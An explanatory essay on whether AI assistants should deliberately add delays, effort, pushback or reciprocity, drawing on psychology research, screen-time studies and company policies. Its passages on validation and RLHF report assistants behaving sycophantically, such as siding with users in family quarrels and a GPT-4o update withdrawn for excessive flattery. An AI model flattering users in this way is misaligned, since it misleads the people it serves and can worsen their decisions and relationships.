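# Should AI assistants deliberately introduce friction, effort or reciprocity?

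## What would it mean for an assistant to add friction, effort or reciprocity?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers messages written in ordinary language. Companies design these assistants to reply at once, ask little of the user and be agreeable. This follows an old rule of software design. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) lists short waiting times among the core principles of classic usability research, and *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) summarizes the usual advice to designers as "make it easy".

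Friction is any deliberate feature that makes an interaction slower, harder or less agreeable than it could be. Some psychologists and designers argue, in the essay *Against frictionless AI* and elsewhere, that assistants need more of it. They worry about overreliance, which means accepting an assistant's output when one's own judgment or a check would have done better. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists frictionless interfaces among the causes of overreliance, because a smooth interface suggests to users that they have nothing to check. Advocates of friction also worry that people who bring a personal conflict to an assistant come away surer of themselves than they should be.

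### One message, five replies

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister over who should drive their father to his hospital appointments. The user called her selfish, and she hung up. The user then asks, "I was right, wasn't I?" An assistant without friction answers within seconds that the user was right and the sister has been taking advantage, and it offers to draft a text telling her so.

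A designer who favours delays or limits would leave the wording of that answer alone and change when, or how often, the user can get one. The reply might appear after a minute's pause, or after the twentieth message about the sister, the app might suggest stopping for the night. Any benefit comes from giving the user time to cool down or do something else. ChatGPT has a mild feature of this sort. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions.

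Or the assistant could ask for effort, meaning mental or practical work from the user. Before offering any view, it could ask the user to write a few sentences telling the story as the sister would tell it. Any benefit would come from doing the thinking, not from waiting. Researchers call a design cognitive forcing when it makes people think or commit to an answer before they see or accept the machine's. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) notes that such designs can reduce overreliance on wrong advice but often make the system harder to use. ChatGPT already has a milder version. When OpenAI announced the break reminders, it also said that the assistant should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons.

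Pushback is a reply that questions, qualifies or contradicts what the user has said. It can come instantly and require no work from the user. The assistant might write that the user had every reason to be tired and cross, but that by the user's own account the sister did all the driving last spring, so calling her "selfish" was unfair. The content of such a reply may help, because the user hears an objection that a sympathetic listener might have kept back.

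The remaining proposal is reciprocity, an exchange of help, attention or disclosure in which receiving creates an expectation of giving back. A friend who had listened to the story for half an hour would expect to be listened to in turn. An assistant might ask the user to come back and report how the next conversation with the sister went, in return for its help with this one. This is supposed to work by creating an obligation, since the user is no longer only a recipient. It is the oddest of the proposals because it is unclear what an assistant could want. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people often flatter each other, whereas almost all the flattery between a person and an AI system comes from the system. Users have nothing to gain by flattering the system, because it has no social status or emotional needs.

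Delay, effort, pushback and reciprocity are separate proposals, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. Evidence that a pause makes people scroll less, for example, doesn't show that an objection would help mend a quarrel. Designs also differ within each category. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) collected 73 friction designs from 24 recent papers and sorted most of them by mechanism: getting the user to contribute more, restricting access to content, or changing the form of the output. None of these mechanisms is an exchange of favours, which suggests that designers have paid little attention to reciprocity. Chen and Gero then built six chatbots and had 24 people use them for short writing tasks. One made users draft a tentative answer before the model replied. Another blurred the reply unless the user held down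 four keys at the corners of the keyboard, which took both hands. A third combined effort and pushback by answering only with Socratic questions that challenged the user's premises.

Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six designs increased people's workload, the time they took and their sense that the text was their own. Effects on what people remembered varied between designs. Chen and Gero concluded that extra effort helped when it went into formulating, interpreting or assembling the answer, but got in the way when it went into meeting the interface's requirements. They had already rejected several ideas as mere obstruction, including shaking text and long lockouts. They reasoned that a long lockout may suit an app that somebody is trying to quit, but risked feeling like a punishment in a chat made of short turns.

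### Friction that serves the company

Companies also add friction for their own benefit, which the economist Richard Thaler (2018) calls "sludge" in *Nudge, not sludge*. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier popularised the "nudge", a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing any option. Nudges were meant to help people choose better "as judged by themselves", whereas sludge works against what people are trying to do. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them telephone during limited hours to cancel. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) defines sludge more broadly, as excessive or unjustified friction that takes people's time or money, or that frustrates or humiliates them, whether or not anyone profits.

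In the largest recent case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's long epic, according to allegations reported by Fortune (2025). The company settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, and must now let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up. By September 2026 it had refunded more than $845 million, according to the FTC. An appeals court struck down a similar federal rule for companies generally before it took effect (Bode, 2026, *NYC Passes Click To Cancel Rules As Lina Khan Lives On*). New York City wrote its own rule, with a starting date of 1 October (TechSpot, 2026, *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect*).

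The same feature can fall on either side of this line. A message limit serves a user who sets it to get to bed on time, but it is a sales device if it disappears when the user pays a monthly fee, even if the company presents it as a way to build healthy habits. Mixed cases are also common. 9to5Mac also reported that OpenAI measures ChatGPT's success by whether people return, not by how long they stay, so it can recommend a break without hurting its own measure of success. The reminder may still help users. But companies can easily claim a good motive, and in *Sludge and Ordeals* Sunstein warns that the usual defences of burdensome procedures, such as protecting privacy or reserving benefits for those who most need them, tend to be much more attractive in principle than in practice.

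### Validation and sycophancy

In the quarrel with the sister, the user is asking for validation. Validating people means telling them that their feelings, views or actions are understandable or right, which may well be true. Sycophancy is validation or agreement that the facts or the situation do not warrant. Du and colleagues define it similarly, as a tendency to validate, amplify or align with a user's assertions excessively or uncritically, and they apply the word to feelings as well as to facts and judgments. An assistant flatters because of how its developers trained and designed it, not because it wants something, as a human flatterer does.

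The sister's case is typical of where assistants go wrong. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader on roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. A common pattern was for Claude to declare the other party in the wrong based only on the user's account. These figures are rough because they depend on another Claude model's judgment of what counts as sycophancy.

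Agreement is often correct. If the sister had emptied their father's bank account, "yes, you were right to be angry" would be accurate, and a lecture on seeing both sides would be a mistake. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, allows for this. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the recommended answer begins "Absolutely!", and the document marks as a violation a reply that uses the question to reflect critically on the nation's history. The Model Spec also directs the assistant to say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, without pretending that the matter is complex.

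It also helps to distinguish acknowledging a user's feelings from judging who was right. An assistant that has heard only the user's side of a quarrel with a sister can say that the user's hurt is understandable, but it seldom has enough information to say that the sister was wrong. Much of the dispute about validation is over whether an assistant can acknowledge the hurt without seeming to blame the sister.

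### How people's choices shape an assistant

Assistants lean towards agreement partly because of how companies train them. A developer starts with a language model that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. People then compare two or more responses to the same message and pick the one they like better. The developer uses records of these choices, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response by how much people would tend to like it. The developer then has the assistant write many responses and repeatedly adjusts it to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It can produce flattery even if nobody intends it, because if people tend, at the moment of choosing, to prefer the reply that says they were right about their sister, the reward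 model will score such replies highly and the assistant will produce more of them.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' preferences also push assistants towards speed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in January 2026 the company shortened the time one of its models spent thinking before it answered, after observing that users prefer faster responses.

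### What people think assistants should do

The industry's default has been to remove effort wherever possible. This approach has worked well outside AI. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* cites a pension scheme that enrols people unless they opt out, and text messages that get more people vaccinated. Removing effort can also be defended as fairer. In conversations that Anthropic studied, some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional. An assistant that makes everyone work for an answer burdens people like them most.

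Others would add friction by default, at least for important decisions. Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview in a newsletter on AI design, leans this way. The interviewee objects to treating friction as inherently bad and recommends small obstacles that make people, and especially groups, act with more awareness. The drawback is that everyone meets these obstacles, including a user who has already thought through a quarrel with their sister and wants a second opinion before she calls back.

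A narrower position allows friction only where the user's own goals call for it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, accepts any reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Friction may be justified if they have said they want to get better at programming or, by extension, if a user mentioned last week that they want to stop losing their temper with their family. But people rarely announce such goals, so the assistant has to infer them, and it becomes paternalistic if it infers too freely. Anthropic warns against this, and against treating unhelpfulness as automatically safe.

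Someone can also object to flattery without wanting any added friction. They would want the assistant to answer the question about the sister immediately and truthfully, without assigning homework, and to disagree only when accuracy requires it. OpenAI comes close to this view in the "Don't be sycophantic" section of its Model Spec, saying that the assistant should not change its stance solely to agree with the user. But OpenAI doesn't fully hold the view, since it also uses break reminders and has a policy of handing the break-up question back to the user.

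Finally, an assistant could let users choose how much friction they get. ChatGPT already has settings for how long the model thinks and how warm it sounds, and a setting for how much it argues would be a small step further. But the users who most need friction might not switch it on. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI to generate ideas, reports that the people who most needed friction were the least willing to accept it; one participant who pasted the AI's output word for word rejected friction outright. This finding comes from a few designers and may not hold generally, but the same could happen in the example of the sister, where the angriest user may have the least patience for a question about the sister's point of view. Choosing the setting in advance, while calm, might partly solve this, provided that the user can't turn it off during the quarrel or doesn't want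 to.

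## Why might effort be good for people?

When options are similarly rewarding, people and other animals learn to avoid the one that takes more work, a tendency psychologists call the principle of least effort. Rats learn to avoid the more tiring arm of a maze, and people avoid mental work too. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* cites experiments in which people chose the less demanding of two tasks even when both took the same time and carried the same risk of error. In another study, people accepted physical pain to avoid mental effort. An assistant that does the work for people therefore gives them what most of them would choose, and anyone who wants to put the work back has to show that it is good for people.

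Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) argued in *The Effort Paradox* that the principle of least effort is incomplete. People avoid effort, but they also often value a thing more because they worked for it, and they sometimes choose an activity because it is hard, as mountaineers do. The review distinguishes the difficulty of a task from the effort a person puts into it. People stop trying when a task is too hard or the reward is too small, so a designer can make an assistant harder to use without getting users to put in more effort.

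The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, the review's lead author, has since helped apply the idea to AI. *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) argues that AI removes difficulties that people need. The essay is a commentary with no new data, and much of the research it relies on was not about AI.

### What the experiments found

The oldest evidence concerns effort justification, the tendency to like something more because one worked or suffered to get it. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills put women through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before they joined a discussion group. The severe initiation was reading obscene passages aloud to the experimenter. All the women then heard the same dull discussion, and those who had the severe initiation liked the group best. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. A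 woman who has embarrassed herself to join a boring group can relieve that discomfort by deciding that the group is interesting. Gerard and Mathewson published a replication in 1966. But the women in the 1959 study endured embarrassment more than they did work, and the experience made them worse judges of the group.

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) studied actual labour. They gave each of 52 students a plain black IKEA storage box, either in pieces to assemble or already built, and then let them bid their own money for it. Students who built their box bid 78 cents on average, and those who got one already built bid 48 cents. Since every box was the same, the builders weren't paying for something better suited to their taste. In a second experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes and bid 23 cents on average for their own. Other people bid 5 cents for the same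 pieces and 27 cents for ones made by experienced folders.

The extra value depended on finishing. People who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's set. Among people who built a set and then took it apart, the bids were 43 cents and 29 cents, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the last experiment, with 39 people, those who completed a storage box bid $1.46 on average, and those whom the experimenters stopped two steps before the end bid 59 cents. If the same holds for assistants, users who give up halfway because an assistant demands too much effort will lose this benefit.

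These studies used small samples and cheap objects, but the basic effect has been replicated. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, found it again and attributed it to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. It is less clear that effort is the cause. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, had children build foam monsters. Five- and six-year-olds valued a monster they had built above an identical one, but three- and four-year-olds did not. The researchers then had some of the older children build a whole monster by attaching ten pieces, while others finished a half-built one by attaching five. Doing twice the work did not make the children value the result more. Sticking on foam pieces is quick and fun, so the extra five may not have felt like effort. But the finding fits the idea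 that people care about having made a thing and care little about how hard it was. If so, an assistant might get most of the effect by having the user make a small contribution. Instant cake mixes may be an example. Norton and colleagues recount that American housewives in the 1950s resisted the mixes because they made baking too easy, and that the mixes caught on after manufacturers changed the recipe so that the cook had to add an egg, though there were probably other reasons too.

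The psychologist Robert Eisenberger argued in 1992 that people can come to value effort itself, as well as what it produces. He called this learned industriousness, and it works through ordinary conditioning. If a reward regularly follows hard work, the feeling of working hard comes to predict the reward and becomes less unpleasant or even welcome. *The pleasure of effort* summarizes early studies in which experimenters rewarded rats or children for doing either a hard task or an easy one. Those rewarded for the hard task later persisted longer and worked harder. More recent experiments used cardiovascular measurements to judge how much effort people put into memory tasks, and rewarded them for that effort whether or not they succeeded. This also made people more willing to take on effortful tasks afterwards.

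Learned industriousness would give an assistant a reason to ask for work even when the work adds nothing to the answer, but only if the effort is rewarded. Useful comments on a draft may make someone readier to write the next one, while boilerplate may do the opposite. Even with such rewards, people may learn to seek effort without learning to enjoy it. A pooled analysis of earlier studies, which PsyPost covered in *New study confirms thinking hard feels unpleasant*, found that mental effort was unpleasant even for university-educated people, who have presumably been rewarded for it for years.

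The most direct support for the essay comes from a 2025 paper in *Cognition* by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht. As Zohar and colleagues summarize it, adding friction to objectively meaningless tasks made people see more purpose and meaning in them. Meaning rose with effort up to a point, then fell once the effort became excessive. In Rotman Insights Hub's *Why a work challenge is a good thing*, Campbell describes a related study and is more cautious about the upper limit. He calls the results there "suggestive" and says that people dislike situations in which they are bound to fail.

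An inverted U is plausible, but to use it a designer would need to know where the peak lies, and that probably differs from person to person. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) modelled each person's responses to effort separately. For some people, value rose steadily with effort; for others it fell, and the rest shifted between the two patterns. Some people who seem to like effort may also just find the task easy. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks overall. Some chose the harder one at times, especially for a larger reward, and they tended to be the people it slowed down least.

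### The argument about intellectual work

Zohar and colleagues use "friction" to mean the difficulty people experience while pursuing a goal, often along with frustration and corrective feedback. This covers more than the features designers add on purpose, and even if difficulty is good for people, it doesn't follow that an assistant should create it.

They argue first that struggling with material helps people understand and remember it, a claim that research on AI tutors tests more directly. Struggle also makes people feel competent and lets them credit a success to themselves, which is much of what makes work meaningful. And when effort is regularly rewarded, people get used to making it. An assistant that hands over finished work deprives the user of the learning, the meaning and the practice at persevering. The essay illustrates this with a hiker and a chairlift passenger who reach the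 same summit. They accept that too much difficulty overwhelms people and that much of AI's appeal lies in removing it, but they worry that AI removes moderate difficulty as well.

They add that the loss may reinforce itself: as people's own efforts look worse beside the machine's, they try less, depend on it more and lose still more motivation. The essay says this "might well" happen, but the evidence is mixed. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) agree that relying on AI can make particular skills decay, but they doubt that it weakens basic cognitive abilities. Practising a cognitive task mostly makes people better at that task. Since training barely improves the underlying abilities, disuse may not weaken them much either. The predicted cycle concerns motivation, though, and on that some of Zohar and Inzlicht's own experiments are mildly reassuring. Across 12 studies with 1,957 people, listed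 in National Affairs' *Inside the mind*, people worked harder when they learned that others chose high effort but did not slacken to match low effort. Seeing colleagues hand their work to AI might therefore not be enough to make someone stop trying, but the studies did not test what happens when a machine does one's own work better.

### The washing-machine objection

Zohar and colleagues consider whether their argument would also count against washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers, which remove effort but which hardly anyone wants to give up. They reply that AI is different because it takes over intellectual and creative work, while earlier machines took over physical or clerical work. But their own evidence includes physical work, such as assembling a storage box and climbing a mountain. If physical effort can make a result more meaningful, they need another reason to worry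 about essays and not about laundry. One possible reason is that people tie their sense of who they are more closely to their thinking than to household chores.

They also reply that AI goes further than a washing machine. The machine removes tedium that offered little learning or meaning, but a chatbot can take someone from first idea to final evaluation without their having to question anything. This is the better answer, though it depends more on the task than on the technology. A historian loses little by having Claude put a bibliography into a journal's house style, but could lose a lot by having it decide what their book should argue. The reply therefore supports effort on some tasks for some people, and an assistant that acted on it would have to recognize which tasks those are.

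### Loneliness as a signal

The essay makes a parallel argument about relationships. It acknowledges that loneliness is miserable and, in large doses, dangerous, since it raises the risk of heart disease, dementia and early death, and that AI can relieve loneliness. In one study it cites, people rated AI-written empathic replies above human ones and felt more heard, but the ratings dropped once people knew that an AI had written them.

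But they argue that loneliness is also a biological signal, like hunger or pain, that people's relationships need attention. The discomfort pushes people to call a friend they haven't seen for months or accept an invitation they would normally refuse. It also makes them work harder at the relationships they have, including at difficult conversations. A companion app can relieve the discomfort without repairing the relationships, so the person has less reason to act. Users also don't have to compromise with the app as they do with friends, and it corrects them much less than friends do. In the quarrel over the hospital appointments, a user who feels bad that night might ring the sister back, but might leave it another week after an evening of being comforted by a chatbot.

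Whether this is right depends on what talking to a companion does for a lonely person. It might supply some of what the person lacks, as food does for someone hungry, or it might only dull the feeling, as a painkiller can hide an injury that needs treatment. The essay cites research for the view that loneliness motivates people to reconnect, but no experiment showing that people reach out less after a chatbot comforts them, so that step is a hypothesis. Its claim that companions agree with "nearly everything we say" is also too strong, at least for general assistants. Anthropic's grader found sycophancy in only a minority of Claude's guidance conversations, even among those about relationships.

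A signal is also useful only to someone who can act on it, as Zohar and colleagues accept. They say it would be cruel to deny a companion to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, or to someone housebound by a disability. They also accept that people late in their careers, who have already learned to persevere, can use AI to save time, whereas younger people risk skipping the experiences that would teach them perseverance. Teachers ask students to show their work for the same reason, even though calculators exist.

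The concession is sensible, but it narrows the conclusion from a case against frictionless AI to a case for protecting people who are still learning something. Age is only a rough guide to who those people are. A 60-year-old surgeon who takes up Portuguese is a beginner, and a 19-year-old programmer may have been writing code for ten years. An assistant often doesn't know a user's age or experience.

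### Is the extra value real?

People who value something more because it was hard may have gained something or may have made a mistake. Both happened in the origami experiment. Folders who enjoyed their crumpled frogs had a real pleasure that harmed nobody. But when Norton and colleagues asked 14 more students what the average student would bid for their cranes, the students guessed 21 cents, about four times what outsiders had paid for the earlier group's origami. Besides growing fond of their cranes, they had overestimated what others would pay for them. The same thing could happen with writing. According to Zohar and colleagues, people ask as much money for their own mediocre prose as for more polished prose written by AI. That is harmless in a diary, but it may lead a job applicant to send the worse letter.

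The finding about meaningless tasks also supports both readings. If extra difficulty makes a pointless task feel purposeful, the feeling of purpose is a poor sign that the task was worth doing. Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025) address this kind of doubt in *Effort paradox redux*, where they consider three explanations of the paradox. People may be crediting effort with good feelings that come from the outcome, in which case effort has no value of its own. Or they may seek effort only when it brings more reward, as the principle of least effort predicts. Or valuing effort may itself be useful, because it keeps people from doing too little as well as too much. Only the last explanation would give an assistant much reason to ask for effort for its own sake.

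This dispute doesn't apply to learning, because a test can show whether people remember more or write better unaided after working harder, however they feel about the work. When the claimed benefit is meaning, most of the evidence is how the person feels, and companies have an interest in producing that feeling. Build-a-Bear, a chain of toy shops, for example, charges customers a premium to put together their own teddy bears.

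### When someone else imposes the effort

An assistant that asks for effort is usually asking someone who came to avoid it. Effort that people didn't choose may still benefit them. Norton and colleagues randomly assigned participants to assemble a box or receive one ready-made, and the builders valued theirs more. Campbell likewise says that making people work harder at an activity makes them find it more meaningful. But nobody had shown those builders a finished box and then refused to give it to them. A user who asks ChatGPT to write a message to their sister, and gets a writing exercise instead, knows that the assistant could have written the message in seconds.

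That knowledge may matter, because cognitive dissonance gives people a reason to justify effort that they feel they chose. Someone who was made to do the work can blame whoever made them do it, and needn't decide it was worthwhile. Other researchers doubt that people dislike effort as such. *The effort hypothesis at the heart of the virtuous circle*, which is about physical exercise, holds that people weigh costs against benefits and keep going as long as the result justifies the work. Similarly, Neuroscience News reported on a 2026 review which argued that people avoid wasted effort, and that schools and employers might do better to make tasks more useful instead of easier. If so, users will put up with work whose point they can see and resent work that looks like an obstacle. Chen and Gero's finding that effort spent on the interface got in the way fits this.

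It may also matter who gets the reward. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, an experiment with 40 people, found that past effort made a reward more valuable when participants earned it for themselves, but that effort lowered the reward's value before, during and after the work when the money went to another person. The sums were small and earned in a laboratory, and the researchers suggest that the result might change if the other person were a friend or relative. But people often ask assistants to help with work for an employer or a client, and the results of the IKEA experiments, in which people bid for things they could take home, may not apply well to such work.

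## Do pauses, limits and reminders change how people use apps and chatbots?

A pause requires less of users than a writing exercise because it takes only a few seconds. Designers have long used pauses, limits and reminders to help people spend less time on their phones, and most of the evidence comes from those efforts.

Pauses, limits and reminders may lead people to use an app less. They may also help people cut only the use they regret, such as an hour of videos at two in the morning, or feel better in general, with less anxiety or more satisfaction with life. Most studies report the amount of use because phones log it automatically, whereas regret and wellbeing have to be measured with questionnaires. But using an app less benefits people only if they would rather have spent the time on something else. This matters more for an assistant than for Instagram, because someone who asks Claude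 fewer questions about a tax form may file a worse tax return.

### A pause before the app opens

People install the app one sec to interrupt their own habits. When they tap an app they have chosen to target, one sec shows a message prompting them to think, makes them wait a moment and offers a button for backing out. Psychologists at the Max Planck Institute and Heidelberg University tested it in a study published in *PNAS* in 2023. One of them, David Grüning, is on the app's team, according to one sec's blog.

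One study tracked 280 users of an app that adds a pause before target apps open. Over six weeks, users backed out an average of 36% of the times they tried to open one. By the end, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, the two changes cut openings by 57%. Mikhail (2023), in *Too much social media can hurt your health*, described this as a 57% fall in usage, but the figure measures openings, not time spent. Users also reported spending less time in the apps and being more satisfied with how they used them. But the study had no group without the pause, and people who install such an app already want to cut down, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

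In a second, online experiment with 500 people, the psychologists tested the app's features separately. The button for backing out reduced viewing of social media clips the most. Making people wait also reduced it, but the message urging them to think had no effect. Designers who want people to stop should therefore give them an easy way out at the moment they hesitate, and shouldn't expect advice to help much.

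### Limits and lockouts

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a much larger test of limits, a randomised experiment with 1,933 smartphone users. Some of them got a tool to set a daily time limit on each app. They usually could not override a limit immediately, as The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) explains. Depending on their subgroup, people who reached a limit could get more time immediately, after a delay of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all.

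People given an optional limit-setting function spent about 22 minutes a day less on a set of especially tempting apps than people without it, a fall of roughly 16% over twelve weeks. This is far below one sec's 57%, but the evidence is firmer because the study measured minutes instead of openings, used a control group, and drew on people who had joined a research study rather than gone looking for a way to cut down.

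The economists also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is partly a habit and that a temporary restraint can have lasting effects. Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which implies that the rest would remain even if everyone had perfect self-control. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but it is about as close as this research comes to measuring use that people don't want.

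Lockouts reduce use more than warnings do, but they also cause more frustration and pressure. *GoalKeeper* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2019) found this by comparing warnings with lockouts of different strengths over four weeks, among 36 people who set their own daily limits. The frustration and pressure arose mainly because people's needs varied from day to day, so a limit that suited one day could block an app they needed the next.

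One way around this is to make the phone gradually more annoying to use. University of Michigan's *Managing screen time by making phones slightly more annoying to use* (2024) describes software that interferes with taps and swipes. In a five-week field experiment with 42 people, it cut both screen time and the number of times people opened an app by around 16% more than a lockout did. People can put up with sluggish taps to finish an important task, but idle scrolling soon stops being fun. This is consistent with Chen and Gero's finding against effort spent on the interface, because their participants were trying to get something done, whereas the Michigan software was meant to get people to leave.

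People open apps less often when they have to type something first, and the effect depends on the length and content of the text. In Kim, Park and colleagues' *LocknType*, people had to wait, type ten digits or type thirty digits before a target app opened. Over three weeks, 40 participants gave up about 13% of the time when they only had to wait, 27% of the time with ten digits and almost half the time with thirty. In a ten-week experiment with 54 people, typing a self-affirming statement cut both how often they opened apps and how long they stayed by more than 25%. This worked better than typing meaningless text or seeing the statement without typing it.

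### Prompts before sharing

Social media companies and psychologists have also used friction to improve what people do instead of reducing how much they do it. An assistant's pushback has a similar purpose, so in that respect these studies are a closer comparison than studies of screen-time apps. In 2020 Twitter began asking users who were about to repost an unopened article whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, but it didn't show that they understood the articles better or chose more wisely what to repost.

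Accuracy prompts, which get people to think about whether a headline is true before they decide whether to share it, have better evidence behind them. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pooled 20 experiments by the researchers' own group, with 26,863 participants, and found that the prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to a control group. The effect did not fade significantly over successive headlines, but people judged them in a single sitting, so this doesn't show whether the prompts would still work after a year of repeated use. The prompts also worked better on people who were more attentive and reflective, so they may work less well on a user who is angry.

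### Less use, less regret or a better life?

The evidence is fairly clear that timers, lockouts and similar tools reduce use. *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-control Tools* (Monge Roffarello and De Russis, 2023) pooled studies of these tools and found a small to medium reduction in time spent on distracting technology.

Evidence on regret is thinner. One sec's users reported more satisfaction with their use, and a German document cites earlier studies in which people also reported more control. But these are self-reports from people who chose the app, and the document comes from the company that makes it. A study could measure regret more directly by asking people after each session whether they were glad they had opened the app. It could then check whether the pause removed more of the bad sessions than of the good ones.

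Results on wellbeing conflict. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies with 4,674 participants and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Their attention, mental health and wellbeing all improved, though they could still call, text and use the internet on a computer. Removing constant internet access from the phone may do more good than giving up one kind of app. Both interventions were far stronger than a pop-up, so these studies give little reason to expect a pop-up alone to make people happier.

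### Why the effects fade, and who chose the friction

Only about a quarter of the participants in Castelo and colleagues' study kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, even though they had volunteered. Companies and researchers who report results only for people still using a tool at the end will make it look better than it is, because the people it irritated will have stopped using it.

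People who stay may start to tap away a pop-up that once made them think. Many tools make this easy. The University of Michigan notes that lockout apps often send a notification offering more time just before the lock. Someone absorbed in a game will usually accept. Stricter blocks can lead to relapse once they end. People can also switch to another app, and spending less time on Instagram means little if they now watch the same clips on YouTube. Switching is especially easy with chatbots, because someone who reaches a limit on ChatGPT can paste their last message into Gemini and continue the conversation.

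The effects of friction don't always fade. One sec's users made fewer attempts to open apps as the weeks went on, and the paid participants in *Digital Addiction* used their phones less even after the payments stopped. Both results fit the idea that friction works best when it breaks a habit, because people then no longer have to resist it each time. Much chatbot use may not be habitual. Someone who opens Claude to ask whether they were unfair to their sister, for example, will still have that question after a pause.

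Most of the successes so far involve friction that people chose, at least in part. Selection partly explains the difference, since people who set limits already want to change. But it can't explain all the results in *Digital Addiction*, which randomly assigned who got the limit function. Choice also lets people fit the friction to their own weak spots. Someone who knows they argue with strangers online after eleven at night can block one app at that hour and leave the rest alone.

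A company or government has to set one rule for everybody, but one sec argues on its blog that a screen-time warning may make one person put the phone down while another feels lectured and scrolls on "out of spite". One sec sells a tool that people choose to use, so it has an interest in saying this, but China's limits on video games give its argument some support. In 2019 the Chinese government restricted most play by under-18s to 90 minutes a day. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible overall fall in heavy gaming after the rule. The data did not identify which players were minors, so the study could have missed a fall among teenagers. Still, a limit that depends on knowing a user's age will fail if teenagers can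 play on an adult's account.

### ChatGPT's break reminders

OpenAI used a pop-up to tell users they had been chatting for a while and ask, "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). The version OpenAI showed had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which closed the app. If the one sec experiment is a guide, this reminder lacks the most effective feature, an easy way to stop, and relies on a message, which had no effect in that experiment.

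OpenAI described the reminders as gentle and, according to 9to5Mac, promised to keep "tuning when and how they show up". That could mean showing them to the people they help most, or making them less noticeable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists the reminders among several changes meant to support people in distress, along with wider access to crisis hotlines. The company does not appear to have published figures on how many people take the suggested break, how soon they return or whether they are glad they stopped. It could find out by leaving the reminder off for a random share of long sessions and asking people about the session the next day.

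Even a perfect reminder for long sessions would miss many of the people psychologists worry about. A user who asks ChatGPT about the same quarrel for ten minutes, six times a day, may never have a long session. A reminder that counted conversations about the quarrel would catch this, but the company would have to track what people talk about.

### What the law now requires

California requires reminders in companion apps, the chatbots sold as friends or partners. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, signed in October 2025, an operator that knows a user is a minor must by default give a clear notification at least every three hours of continuing conversation, telling the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The duty to adults is narrower. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable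 person would otherwise be misled into thinking it human.

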